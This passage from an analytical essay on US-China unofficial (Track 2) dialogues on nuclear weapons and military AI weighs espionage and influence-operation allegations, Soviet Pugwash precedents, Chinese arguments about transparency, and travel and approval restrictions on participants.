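China's government denied the thefts, and scholars at Stanford published a long critique of the committee's evidence. In their own 1999 assessment, US intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage. They listed contact with scientists among its other sources but could not determine how much each source had contributed. The best-known alleged theft, of information on the W-88 warhead, had taken place by 1992, before the exchanges began. Wen Ho Lee, the Los Alamos scientist whom investigators suspected in that case, pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling classified information,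 and the government dropped the other 58 counts.

China very probably spied on the American nuclear program. The evidence that the laboratory exchanges helped it do so is much weaker, but the exchanges still ended.

### Coordinated messages

The claim about messaging is easier to test, because people at a meeting can usually tell whether they are hearing a conversation or a speech. In 2021, after a newspaper reported on a closed "China-Canada Track Two Dialogue", the Centre for International Policy Studies at the University of Ottawa published a critique by someone who had run several unofficial dialogues between Iran and the United States. *China-Canada Dialogue* calls the meeting less a Track 2 than "a high-level Chinese lobbying campaign".

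The commentary's test is whether participants eventually stop repeating official positions and start exchanging ideas. The author thought that in this meeting, Chinese officials, some with unofficial titles, told influential Canadians what Ottawa had to do to improve relations and showed little interest in the reply. The author relied on press reports and quoted none of the participants, so this judgment is secondhand. But the author had also attended many other unofficial meetings in Asia with Chinese participants, and thought the people Beijing sent came only to deliver a message.

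The author still wanted such meetings to continue. Iranian participants had also spent years making statements, then usually went home and reported that the Americans were not persuaded. When both governments became serious about a nuclear deal during President Obama's second term, the attendees changed quickly and some of the dialogues fed ideas into the official negotiations. If the organizers had given up earlier, those channels would not have existed. The author supported continuing only if nobody had illusions about what the meetings were in the meantime.

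China's political system makes it easier for its delegates to coordinate their message. Bouffard and Lanteigne, in *China and “Deep Bench” Diplomatic Power*, argue that Chinese delegates have clear mandates and unified messaging, while American diplomats answer to competing agencies and to Congress. They write mainly about official diplomacy, and their advice to Washington includes expanding its own Track 2 networks.

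The accusation against the Sanya Initiative is more serious, because critics allege that Chinese messages reached American policymakers through retired American commanders. Admiral Bill Owens, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, helped launch the initiative in 2008 as a series of meetings between retired generals and admirals from both countries. The Chinese partner was the China Association for International Friendly Contact.

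The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional advisory body, examined the initiative in a late draft of its 2011 annual report but cut the passage before publication. According to the draft, obtained by the Washington Free Beacon, the association was a front for the PLA's liaison department, which conducts propaganda and psychological operations against foreign militaries. Xiong Guangkai, a retired general who had once run PLA intelligence, was the leading Chinese participant in the first two rounds. He also chaired CIISS, the institute linked to military intelligence, and was one of the generals who met Americans from the Beijing nuclear dialogue.

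The draft's most specific allegation was that the Chinese generals asked the Americans to press for a delay in the Pentagon's annual report on China's military. Ronald Fogleman, a former Air Force chief of staff, reportedly put the idea to US officials, without success. The Free Beacon could not reach Fogleman. Owens confirmed that the Chinese had raised the Pentagon report at the first meeting but said he had never lobbied anyone to change it. He also said that senior officials knew of and supported the project, and that he consulted closely with the US embassy and policymakers in Washington.

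The rest of the draft's evidence for influence is weaker because it consists largely of similarities between the Americans' statements and Beijing's. Owens, for example, had written that the law behind US arms sales to Taiwan was "not in our best interest". A group led by Admiral Joseph Prueher, another participant, said in 2011 that US involvement with Taiwan "should be re-examined", as quoted by the Taipei Times (2011). Retired officers who already held such views would have been more likely to accept an invitation to Sanya. To show that the meetings changed their minds, the commission would have needed to know what they thought before they went.

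It is not clear why the commission dropped the passage. Its chairman that year, William Reinsch, said he supported the decision but gave no reason. An unnamed US official told the Free Beacon that some commissioners and Sanya participants had worried about portraying the program negatively.

The series continued under other American organizers. The 2018 round received money from the China-United States Exchange Foundation, according to the EastWest Institute's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative Dialogue* (2021). Tung Chee-hwa, who founded that Hong Kong foundation, was then a vice chairman of China's top political advisory body. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, later took over the series. The center's *The US-China Military-to-Military Dialogue* (2024) describes a new name, new leadership and a new funding base for the November 2023 meeting in Beijing, but the Chinese co-host was the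 same association as before. Active-duty officers from both countries observed the ninth round, according to the Stimson Center's *U.S.-China Sanya Initiative*, so the meetings have not always been purely Track 2.

Alex Joske, an Australian researcher, has made the strongest public case that a Chinese think tank, the China Reform Forum in Beijing, was an intelligence operation. The forum presented itself as reform-minded and close to China's leadership. Joske told Kuo (2023), in *‘Spies and Lies’*, that the Ministry of State Security had run it from the start and that many of the ministry's officers had posed as the forum's leaders and scholars. The US embassy treated some of these officers as sources and quoted them in dozens of cables. Joske also says that officers behind the forum tried to blackmail or corrupt some of the foreign scholars they met.

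The forum's main message was that China would rise peacefully. Zheng Bijian, its best-known figure, gave a widely circulated speech on the theme in November 2003, and Henry Kissinger called the idea a "quasi-official policy statement", according to The National Interest's *How Spies Spread the Myth of China’s Peaceful Rise*, a review of Joske's book. Joske says the undercover officers privately told foreigners that China would inevitably become a democracy.

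This problem is subtler than the one in the Canadian critique. Visitors can discount an official line, but they are likely to believe a Chinese scholar who quietly expresses hope for democracy, because the scholar seems to be taking a risk.

Joske argues more convincingly about who ran the forum than about what it achieved. He thinks contact with the forum partly explains why Washington later urged China to become a "responsible stakeholder" in the international order. But American leaders also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to hope for a cooperative China, and would probably have hoped for one without the forum. Joske acknowledges that some scholars still think Beijing meant what it said about a peaceful rise and later changed its policy. If they are right, the ministry was using a covert channel to spread a message that was true at the time. The forum does not appear to have answered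 his allegations publicly.

Joske does not think the forum was unique. In his 2023 testimony to the commission that had dropped the Sanya passage, *China's Global Influence and Interference Activities*, he said that the Ministry of State Security and the PLA run several organizations that look like ordinary Party outreach bodies but whose staff are undercover officers. He traced the practice to 1939, when Zhou Enlai, later China's premier, recommended "nestling intelligence in the united front", the Party's name for its work with people outside its ranks. Joske added that outreach and intelligence are separate kinds of work, even if the Party deliberately combines them.

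### Avoiding official talks

The claim that Beijing uses unofficial talks as a substitute for official ones rests mainly on the nuclear dialogues. In 2006 President Bush proposed talks between the commander of China's missile force and the head of US Strategic Command. Beijing agreed to one official seminar of experts, held at the Pentagon in April 2008. It then postponed the follow-up over a US arms sale to Taiwan, and according to Yao, the official talks never regained momentum.

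The unofficial dialogues continued for another 11 years and grew. Chinese officers and officials could hear Americans explain US nuclear policy and raise their own worries about missile defense without committing their government to anything. Roberts calls the dialogues "essentially the only game in town". The Pentagon agency that paid for them understandably came to feel that Beijing had no reason to move to official talks.

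But ending the unofficial talks did little to bring Beijing to official ones, which suggests that they were not what had kept it away. The two governments did not hold official arms control talks until November 2023, four years after the last unofficial round, and China suspended them the following July, again because of arms sales to Taiwan. This evidence is inconclusive, because many other things had gone wrong between the two countries by then. Still, China had its own reason to avoid official talks, since its nuclear arsenal was much smaller than the American one and it did not want to be drawn into arms control on American terms.

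The claim that unofficial talks prevent official ones fits AI less well, because the two governments held official talks in 2024 and again in 2026 while the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was running. A critic could reply that the published agenda for the official talks leaves out weapons, which suits Beijing if it would rather discuss military AI in talks that can't bind it. But the United States also had to agree to that agenda.

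### From these cases to the AI talks

None of these cases came from a dialogue on military AI. Mallory's recruiter found him online, and Jin allegedly sought out officials she already knew. The Sanya Initiative and the China Reform Forum resemble the AI talks more closely, but the published evidence about them concerns influence more than stolen technology.

The AI talks share some of these features. Liu Chong, a Chinese participant in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, came from CICIR, which reportedly has ties to state security. The organizers openly named CICIR as Liu's employer, so the Americans could take the connection into account. Some supporters of the talks would even consider such reporting lines an advantage, because they want Beijing to hear what Americans think.

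The lack of a court case is only weak evidence that the AI talks are free of intelligence gathering. Jin and Pauken were charged under a law on foreign agents acting inside the United States, while the Brookings–Tsinghua group has generally met in third countries. A participant who listens to an unclassified discussion in Bali and describes it to an intelligence officer in Beijing has probably broken no American law.

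## The case that ties to the state make Chinese participants worth meeting

Some Americans assume that Chinese intelligence is present at these meetings and don't mind. The unnamed former official who spoke to DefenseScoop about the Thailand round was sure that somebody at every meeting had the job of collecting information on the Americans. "We actually want to impart information," the official said, and added that a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster.

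This reply makes sense for anyone who wants to change what the Chinese state does. An American who wants the PLA to test its autonomous weapons more carefully gains little by persuading a professor who never speaks to an officer. If a participant has to report to a ministry, the argument at least reaches a reader in government. But the reply covers only what the Americans mean to pass on, not what they disclose by accident, such as an engineer's remark that a target-recognition program fails in heavy rain.

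*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, published by Founders Pledge, gives a fuller version of the argument. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, and it made or recommended a $100,000 grant to the Brookings dialogue on AI. It does not recommend paying for talks with no link to policymaking. A foreign donor can finance research and lobbying in Washington but has few ways to do so in Beijing. A dialogue with well-connected Chinese participants, at $100,000 to $300,000 a session, is therefore a fairly cheap way to bring a problem to the attention of people there.

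An interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from the Ministry of State Security and other agencies. Founders Pledge thinks this may help ideas reach the Chinese government, but warns that participants can also use the dialogues to spread false claims, for example by exaggerating their country's military capabilities.

The funder's account also suggests who convened the Thailand talks. The funder says the unnamed official took part in a dialogue on AI and biology that it funded, and it lists a €115,000 grant for a session on that subject run by the Geneva nonprofit INHR and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association. Those two now seem likelier hosts than the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, whose work covered similar topics. If they were the hosts, the Chinese convenor was the association that Vice Premier Qian Qichen had said would convey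 China's policy to the outside world.

David Edelman's point that the talks rest on mutual interest, not trust, also supports the case for state ties, although he did not use it that way. He told Brookings that both countries worry about terrorists and other non-state groups using AI for biological or cyber attacks. A Chinese participant can take home a warning about such attacks without being independent, or even candid, but needs someone in government to give it to. The argument is weaker for military AI, because each government's interest in safe weapons competes with its interest in better ones.

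Edelman said that Track 2 could never claim more access than Track 1, and that he hoped it would contribute better ideas. The two governments held their first official session on AI that September, after he spoke, so diplomats can now carry some messages themselves. Unofficial participants therefore need to offer something diplomats can't, which usually takes some independence.

### Access and independence

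Herbert Kelman, a Harvard social psychologist, ran private workshops for Israelis and Palestinians from the 1970s onwards. He wanted participants to rethink the conflict during the workshop and then bring their new ideas into politics. Serving officials could do the latter, but their positions made it hard for them to think aloud. Kelman therefore preferred politically influential people who held no office, such as party figures, former officers, journalists and scholars whom leaders listened to.

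Kelman's preference assumes that people can speak more freely after leaving office. A retired PLA general or a former vice foreign minister at Tsinghua fits that preference on paper, but the Chinese Communist Party can still discipline retired members, so a former official may keep the access without gaining much freedom to speak.

Herman Kraft, a political scientist in the Philippines, called this trade-off the "autonomy dilemma" in a 2000 article. He argued that close links with governments give unofficial groups privileged information and a chance to influence policy directly, but also make them less critical. The article was reprinted in *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*, from the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a network of Track 2 institutes.

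His main example was a group of Southeast Asian think tanks that met the region's foreign ministers every year. In 1997 some of its members drafted a statement criticizing Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia. Other members objected that it would interfere in another country's affairs, and the group never issued it. Several of the newer member institutes were government agencies. The draft still reached some foreign ministers' desks, and the same government connections that kept the group from issuing it may have helped it get there.

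Kraft wrote that activist groups, by contrast, could say what they liked about human rights or East Timor but had no audience able and willing to act on it.

In a postscript added in 2009, Kraft described how Beijing's representatives in CSCAP had insisted that scholars from Taiwan could attend its general conference only if they came from a pre-approved list. He saw this as an example of the autonomy dilemma, since the network was accepting limits to keep China involved. But he also thought the accommodation had been worthwhile, because official regional meetings were giving some CSCAP reports a prominent place. Brian Job describes an earlier success in the same CSCAP volume. Governments had failed to agree on a definition of "preventive diplomacy", and in 2001 they took up CSCAP's working definition. A definition is a modest result, but the Brookings–Tsinghua group has also put much of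 its effort into definitions.

Job's account of India and Pakistan is less encouraging. Serving officials there mostly refused to attend unofficial talks, which one critic dismissed as "dove to dove debates". Organizers also tried inviting retired officials, who apparently repeated the standard government positions. Their government connections did not solve the problem, because they had little new to report to officials at home.

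### Soviet scientists at the Pugwash meetings

The best evidence that experts from a closed state can change its policy comes from the Soviet Union. In July 1957, 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss the dangers of nuclear weapons, and the meetings became a regular series. In *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020), the historian Alison Kraft and her coauthor Sachse write that the organizers had to watch constantly for manipulation by Moscow. The organizers also sought out Western scientists with ties to the political establishment, partly because those scientists could reach governments.

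Soviet scientists did not attend Pugwash meetings independently of the state. *The paradox of state strength*, a 1995 article by the American political scientist Matthew Evangelista, cites a request from January 1960 in Communist Party files. The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and a colleague proposed to the Party's Central Committee that a delegation go to a Pugwash meeting in Geneva on nuclear testing. The Party Secretariat considered the proposal the next month.

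Scientists under these constraints still had influence. In *The paradox of state strength*, Evangelista (1995) found that a network of disarmament advocates from several countries had considerable success in shaping Soviet policy in the 1980s, including on nuclear testing and missile defense. After 1989 the advocates were freer to promote their ideas but less effective at getting the government to adopt them.

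Evangelista told the Canadian peace researcher Metta Spencer that civilians in the old Soviet system had trouble reaching the top leaders, but if an idea caught on with them, the state carried it out (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, in Spencer 1994). He said that once the Party lost its monopoly on power, Gorbachev faced too many competing pressures for a scientist's advice to count as much. Evangelista's later book, which Founders Pledge quotes, adds that Soviet moderates depended on foreign contacts even for basic figures on the military balance, because their own government kept them secret. At times the American scientists understood the risks in more detail while the Soviet scientists had better access to policymakers, so the two groups needed each other.

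In 1986 Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, used his access to arrange for a private American group to set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. This weakened the common Western argument that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its own soil. No dissident could have arranged it. Andrei Sakharov, the nuclear physicist who became the best-known Soviet dissident, wrote a letter to Pugwash in 1982 that never reached that year's anniversary meeting and arrived in the West months later, according to *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper on his criticism of Soviet science diplomacy.

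The comparison with China has limits, because Gorbachev wanted to end the arms race and was looking for ways to do it. The successes of the 1980s therefore owe something to him as well as to the scientists. Pugwash had a more mixed record under earlier Soviet leaders. In the early 1960s its participants proposed sealed seismic detectors as a way around Soviet objections to foreign inspectors. Two senior American officials credited the idea with helping the deadlocked test-ban talks, though the 1963 treaty did not use it.

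Founders Pledge says it is very uncertain how far the Soviet lessons apply to China, but notes that Xi has concentrated power even further. A leader that powerful can adopt an outsider's idea over the army's objections, but can also reject one that every expert supports.

The Soviet evidence is also better than anything available on China. Writing for ISSF, an online forum on international security, Evangelista recalls working in the archives of the Central Committee, the Foreign Ministry and the Academy of Sciences. Comparable Chinese files on the nuclear and AI dialogues are closed, so for now Americans mostly have to rely on what Chinese participants tell them.

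### When Beijing rejected its experts' advice

By 2013 the Obama administration had waited two years for Beijing to answer its invitation to official talks on strategic stability, meaning how to avoid giving either side a reason to use nuclear weapons or race to build more. Chinese experts in the Beijing and Hawaii nuclear dialogues thought their government should accept, but Roberts reports that the Party rejected their "apparently unanimous" advice. He adds that by 2018 their arguments for official talks were being ignored.

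The Chinese team in Beijing had good connections, but they were not enough for it to succeed. By Yao Yunzhu's account, it included officers from the General Staff and the missile force, ambassadors who negotiated arms control, and weapons scientists. She thought it covered nearly the whole of China's nuclear policy community.

The example has limits as evidence. The Americans probably learned of the advice from the Chinese experts themselves, who may have wanted to seem sympathetic. Roberts says that some of the experts wanted to reduce nuclear risks, while others mainly wanted another way to condemn American weapons programs. China's leaders may also have considered the advice carefully and still refused official talks because such talks did not suit them. No public evidence links the experts' earlier advice to Beijing's agreement to hold such talks in 2023.

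American leaders did not listen much better. According to Roberts, US policy did not adapt to what the dialogues had revealed. Chinese participants kept asking whether Washington accepted mutual vulnerability, in which each country could retaliate after a nuclear attack by the other, and Washington never answered. Roberts himself worked on nuclear policy at the Pentagon for four of those years, so in Washington too, having a supporter of the dialogue inside the government was not enough to change policy.

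The Chinese participants' connections were more useful for explaining Beijing to the Americans. In 2008 the Americans learned of a high-level review of China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese participants told them that Party leaders had decided to address doubts about the country's small arsenal by improving its weapons before adding many more. A scholar with no government contacts would probably not have known this. By 2020, though, China was building up its forces so quickly that Roberts doubted whether the policy still held.

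Li Bin, the Tsinghua physicist, goes further in Roberts's volume, writing that official and unofficial contact between American and Chinese experts significantly helped to prepare the nuclear test-ban treaty and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. He was on China's delegation to the test-ban negotiations, so he saw some of this himself. In both cases governments were already negotiating, or wanted to. Expert access may be worth much more in those conditions than when leaders have decided not to talk. Lewis Dunn, a former American arms control official who attended many of the nuclear dialogues, similarly wrote that any dialogue would achieve far less without a commitment from both countries' leaders.

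### Signs that a message got through

Participants are useful messengers when they can bring back answers from people who were not at the meeting. Dunn says Chinese participants kept telling the Americans that the time was not ripe for official nuclear talks, but the Americans never learned why, or when it would be ripe. Participants who could discuss the decision with the people making it, and were allowed to talk about it afterwards, might have returned with specific objections that the Americans could try to meet.

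In 2020, some people in the PLA apparently feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former Pentagon policymaker told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials had raised this fear through Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues, and that word of it reached the Pentagon's leaders. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then called his Chinese counterpart to say that no attack was coming. Milley told the Senate in 2021 that intelligence reports had prompted the call, so the dialogues may only have confirmed what Washington already knew. Still, Chinese participants with no link to the PLA would have had no such warning to pass on.

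Stronger evidence of influence in Beijing would be a specific change in Chinese policy that followed the talks, departed from Beijing's earlier position and had no simpler explanation. The claims made for the AI talks do not meet that standard. The unnamed official told DefenseScoop that the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023 would probably not have produced results on AI if Track 2 talks had not made officials comfortable with the subject. But ChatGPT had been public for a year by then, and both governments had just attended an international summit on AI safety in Britain, so officials hardly needed private talks to bring AI to their attention. Whether the talks influenced the 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons is similarly contested.

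The Thailand series is a better test because its proposals are more specific. In one exercise, a faulty algorithm causes a weapon from one of two invented countries, Blue-Land and Green-Land, to kill the other country's pilot. The players found that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. The unnamed official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had come wanting to discuss broad principles.

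The group then worked on standards for investigating such accidents, under which a country would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault. If the PLA adopted a rule like that, especially in the group's own wording, the talks would be a plausible source. Public accounts of the talks do not mention any such rule, but the PLA could adopt one without announcing it, and the Americans who proposed it might never find out.

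## How Chinese participants describe the imbalance

Chinese participants who have written about these talks say little about independence. Yao Yunzhu and Li Bin, writing in 2020 about the nuclear dialogues, describe a different imbalance in the volume edited by Roberts. In their account, the United States is the stronger military power, its policy changes after elections, and it has made it harder for Chinese experts to attend. Xiao Qian and other members of the CISS team have since written about AI, and they don't always repeat the older arguments.

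### Why the weaker side keeps secrets

Americans at the nuclear dialogues complained that China was the least open of the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chinese participants answered by pointing to China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. A country can make that promise safely only if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, and China had few weapons to retaliate with. If the United States knew how many there were and where, it could destroy most of them in a first strike and count on missile defenses to stop the rest. The United States, with its far larger arsenal, could publish its own numbers at little risk.

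Washington published its nuclear warhead numbers in May 2010, announcing that it had cut its stockpile from 31,225 in 1967 to 5,113 in 2009. Many analysts saw this as an attempt to press China to do the same, according to Teng Jianqun's *Transparency Conceals Fear* (2010), an article translated from a Chinese-language newspaper in Singapore.

Oriana Skylar Mastro, an American political scientist, found similar reasoning in more than 100 authoritative Chinese sources. One argument was that openness gives an opponent operational advantages, and another was that openness makes war more likely while one power is overtaking another. Her "vulnerability hypothesis" is that rising powers tend to reject military transparency for reasons like these.

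"Transparency should not be the objective," Li writes in the Roberts volume, because it is only a tool for reaching stability. He proposes that the two sides aim instead for "asymmetrical strategic stability", in which they exchange different promises. The United States would assure China that it does not intend to undermine China's ability to retaliate, and China would assure the United States that it does not intend to match the size of the American arsenal.

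The Americans could not check China's promise without knowing roughly how many weapons China had, so Li's bargain would still need some of the openness that Beijing resists. The Chinese also had a fair complaint, because Washington would not say how much missile defense it considered enough, and they needed to know this to judge whether their weapons could still get through.

The argument from weakness also justifies keeping some secrets better than others. Hu Side, whom Yao calls China's top nuclear scientist, once gave the Americans a detailed briefing on how China was modernizing its arsenal. He could presumably explain why China was building new weapons without revealing where it kept them.

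A military can likewise publish its rules for approving an autonomous weapon without revealing how well any weapon works. The Pentagon's directive, for example, requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. At the 2025 Brookings webinar, Jacquelyn Schneider said the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

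Beijing has issued a position paper on military AI. In the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University, a member of the Chinese team, describes it as a call for all countries, especially major powers, to act with prudence and responsibility. This call states a principle rather than a procedure, and China's military weakness does not explain why the PLA could not publish a procedure too.

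Qi gives a newer reason for nuclear secrecy. He warns that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces, and the weaker side might then think it had to use its weapons or lose them.

### Whether China is still the weaker side

China has almost tripled its stockpile of nuclear warheads since 2019, according to US government assessments cited in Foreign Affairs' *China and America Are Courting Nuclear Catastrophe* (2026). The American stockpile is still several times larger, so China can still argue that it is the weaker side. But a bigger Chinese force is more likely to survive an attack, and Washington has more reason to ask how big it will get. Li wrote in 2020 that China had no plan to seek parity, but outsiders can't check whether it is keeping to that because Beijing does not publish its warhead numbers.

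The buildup may also give China less reason to hide the size of its arsenal, if that size is meant to deter. The editor who introduced *中国与美国正在走向核灾难* ("China and the United States Are Heading for Nuclear Catastrophe"), by Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote that China now thinks it needs a larger arsenal for its deterrent to work.

It is harder to argue that China is weak in AI. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that top Chinese models trailed their American rivals by only about 3 percent on benchmark scores in October 2026, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to China Daily. The scores are weak evidence about the PLA's own systems, which may be further behind or ahead.

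The Chinese team doesn't claim that China is weak in AI either. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao calls China and the United States the world's two leading AI powers and says both have a responsibility to reduce the risks. Qi suggests "limited two-way transparency", in which the two countries might eventually share some of their testing practices and safety information. He also outlines what they could quickly tell each other after an AI-related incident, including when it happened, what it affected, how sure they were about who caused it, and whether someone might have faked the evidence. These proposals apply equally to both countries. Chinese experts would find it hard to claim equal standing in AI while also arguing that China should be exempt from disclosure as the weaker power.

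Sun Chenghao of CISS is more cautious. He writes in the same collection that nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term.

### Confidence from the top

Li also writes in the Roberts volume that attacks on dialogues are politically destructive, and that participants need some assurance that their meetings are "legal and mutually beneficial". He does not name a case, but an obvious example is the collapse of the nuclear laboratory exchanges in 1998, amid American allegations of spying. Scientists could come under suspicion for taking part even though the exchanges had official approval.

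Chinese officials make a more demanding version of the argument. They say the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before taking on nuclear issues, according to *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024). Li asked governments to protect dialogues, which they could do while relations were bad. The officials' condition would delay nuclear talks until relations improved, even though the danger of a crisis is greatest when relations are poor. Beijing could also keep delaying talks by saying that the relationship was not yet stable enough.

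Agreement between leaders has not always been enough to secure talks. Presidents Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed in 1997 to hold a high-level nuclear dialogue, but Roberts reports that China was then reluctant to hold it. In 2020, Chinese and American experts were divided over whether official talks could begin without a clear commitment from both presidents.

AI is a better example of leaders going first. Official talks had been frozen for two years when Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, and officials met four months later. Treasury Secretary Bessent counted the planned talks on AI "protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

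The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, however, began in 2019 without waiting for better relations. Xiao said at the Brookings webinar that governments might not be ready to discuss the subject directly, so scholars should go ahead and prepare. Her *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) makes a similar case for official talks. According to the editor's note to the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), she believes dialogue cannot end strategic competition but can help manage shared risks and build technical confidence.

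Xiao and Li may differ partly because they work in different settings. A meeting of university scholars in Bali needs less protection from higher authorities than one with serving missile officers in Beijing. Sun's position is between theirs. On military matters, he would first build on principles leaders have already endorsed, rather than "rushing into" substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation. He would leave some definitions to Track 2, such as which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons should stay under human control.

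### American ties and American elections

Chinese participants could reasonably point out that the Americans are close to their government too. In the Roberts volume, Yao lists the serving officials from three departments and the retired four-star commanders on the American team as signs that the nuclear dialogues were thriving, not as a complaint. The Pentagon also paid for the meetings, so a Chinese participant might well have thought that both delegations were semi-official.

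A stronger Chinese argument is that American policy doesn't last. Yao dates the "golden times" of the dialogues mostly to the Obama years and says they ended when Trump took office in 2017. Li writes that American nuclear experts had not wanted China in arms control negotiations, because taking part would have raised its nuclear status. The Trump administration then pressed China to join, and Chinese experts could not tell why the policy had changed.

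They had similar trouble with missile defense. American administrations since Clinton's had assured China that US defenses were not meant to cancel out its deterrent. Roberts reports that after Congress deleted the word "limited" from the law on national missile defense and the Trump administration promised to expand the system, Chinese experts concluded that Washington had dropped the assurance.

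This is a problem for unofficial talks because a former official can explain one administration's thinking accurately and have no influence on the next. Colin Kahl, for example, led the American team in the AI dialogue both before and after the administration he had served left office. But Chinese policy also changes, as the nuclear buildup shows. Sun also sees some continuity in Washington, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues that both Democratic and Republican administrations have recognized the need to engage China on AI.

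CISS does research commissioned by China's foreign, science and finance ministries, much as RAND does for American agencies. The two sides differ more in what participants can say publicly about their own government.

The Roberts volume is a small example of the imbalance. Although the Energy Department sponsored the work through his laboratory, Roberts wrote that American thinking about China often seemed underdeveloped and that the United States had invested too little in China expertise. Yao and Li direct most of their criticism at Washington. Li comes closest to faulting Beijing when he regrets that both countries had sent messages through "big diplomatic gestures".

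Yao and Li may agree with their government, so the two chapters cannot prove that they felt constrained. American ties constrain people in a different way, even where the jobs and funding look similar. American laboratory staff and former officials with clearances also have to submit some of their writing for review before publication, but that review is meant to catch secrets, and an American who passes it can still say that the policy is wrong.

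### Visas, airports and sanctions

Yao says that US visas became harder to get after relations worsened, that several Chinese participants were harassed at American airports, and that those who got in faced new security restrictions. Chinese participants worried about their personal safety and became less keen to attend. Li, also writing in the Roberts volume, adds that US sanctions had affected organizations that traditionally took part.

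When the Pentagon's agency ended the nuclear dialogues, one reason it gave the Chinese was the falling seniority of their delegation. If Yao is right, the United States helped cause that decline, because American border officials were apparently making the trip to Hawaii unpleasant for the Chinese experts whose travel the Pentagon was paying for.

The complaint about American visas explains less about the Beijing dialogue, since Chinese generals don't need one to attend a meeting there. It last met in 2017, while the Hawaii dialogue, where visas did matter, met again in 2018 and 2019. China postponed the 2018 Beijing round more as a political protest against sanctions on the PLA's equipment department than because of any practical obstacle.

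Neither Yao nor Li names anyone who was refused a visa, says when or how often refusals happened, or describes what happened at the airports. American officials also had legitimate reasons to question visitors with military ties, given China's record of espionage. The deterrent effect is still plausible, because a senior officer can decline an invitation much more easily than a junior scholar who needs foreign contacts. Rough treatment at the border could therefore make delegations less senior before it made them smaller.

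These complaints date from 2020. The Brookings–Tsinghua group avoids much of the visa problem by meeting in third countries. When Xiao described the group's difficulties in 2025, she mentioned sanctions and worsening relations but not visas.

### New American limits on American participants

Since 2025 the Pentagon has also made it harder for its staff to attend outside events. On July 14, 2025, it withdrew senior officials from the Aspen Security Forum, a large annual conference in Colorado, the day before it opened. A spokesperson said the forum promoted "the evil of globalism", according to Axios' *Pentagon abruptly withdraws from Aspen Security Forum* (2025). In an internal email ten days later, the department barred its staff indefinitely from taking part in such events, SOFX's *Pentagon Suspends Participation in Think Tank and Research Events* (2025) reported.

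A September 15 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the blanket suspension with a vetting system. The Pentagon may turn down any organization it thinks has not behaved professionally, but officials may meet people who disagree with Pentagon policies (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)). The rules cover events not organized by the US government, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*. Published accounts mostly cover speaking in public, so it is unclear how the Pentagon treats closed dialogues.

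Hegseth went further on February 27, 2026, ending many of the fellowships that let senior officers spend a year at a civilian institution. *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026), issued by the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists Brookings, CSIS and MIT among the cancelled places. Researchers told NOTUS that the cuts would separate the military from institutions studying AI and other technologies that it calls priorities. The cuts also remove one way for officers to get to know the Brookings scholars who work on the AI dialogue.

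The fellowship cuts took effect in the 2026–27 academic year. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have repealed the September 2025 rules. Approval for serving officers and civilian staff therefore now depends partly on what the Pentagon thinks of the host. The rules probably affect only one of the twelve Americans publicly named in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Jackie Kerr, who worked at the Pentagon's National Defense University in 2024.

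## How freely participants can speak

A Chinese professor who wants to discuss military AI with Americans usually needs permission first, and the person who grants it has good reasons to refuse. Under the procedure, called *shenpi* (review and approval), scholars at Chinese universities and institutes apply to their employer's international office, or sometimes to a government authority, before each activity that involves foreigners (Zhang 2022, *Chinese Governance of International Academic Exchanges*).

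The procedure has spread to interviews with foreign media and to events in China that foreigners organize. In 2020, when the pandemic moved meetings online, universities extended it to webinars. Scholars had to apply 15 days ahead to attend a foreign webinar and three months ahead to organize one. Zhang found no central order behind these rules, but universities in different parts of China had issued them in almost identical language, which suggests that officials coordinated them. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also met online during the pandemic, but it is unclear whether the rules covered meetings that a Chinese university co-hosted.

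Some restrictions have little to do with speech. In 2015 the education ministry capped most single-country work trips at five days and most groups at six scholars. These limits grew out of Xi's campaign against corruption, and the same document told scholars not to bring their spouses. In 2019 the ministry let 75 leading universities approve their own staff's travel. Zhang doubts this made travel much easier, because university administrators can be as cautious as ministry officials.

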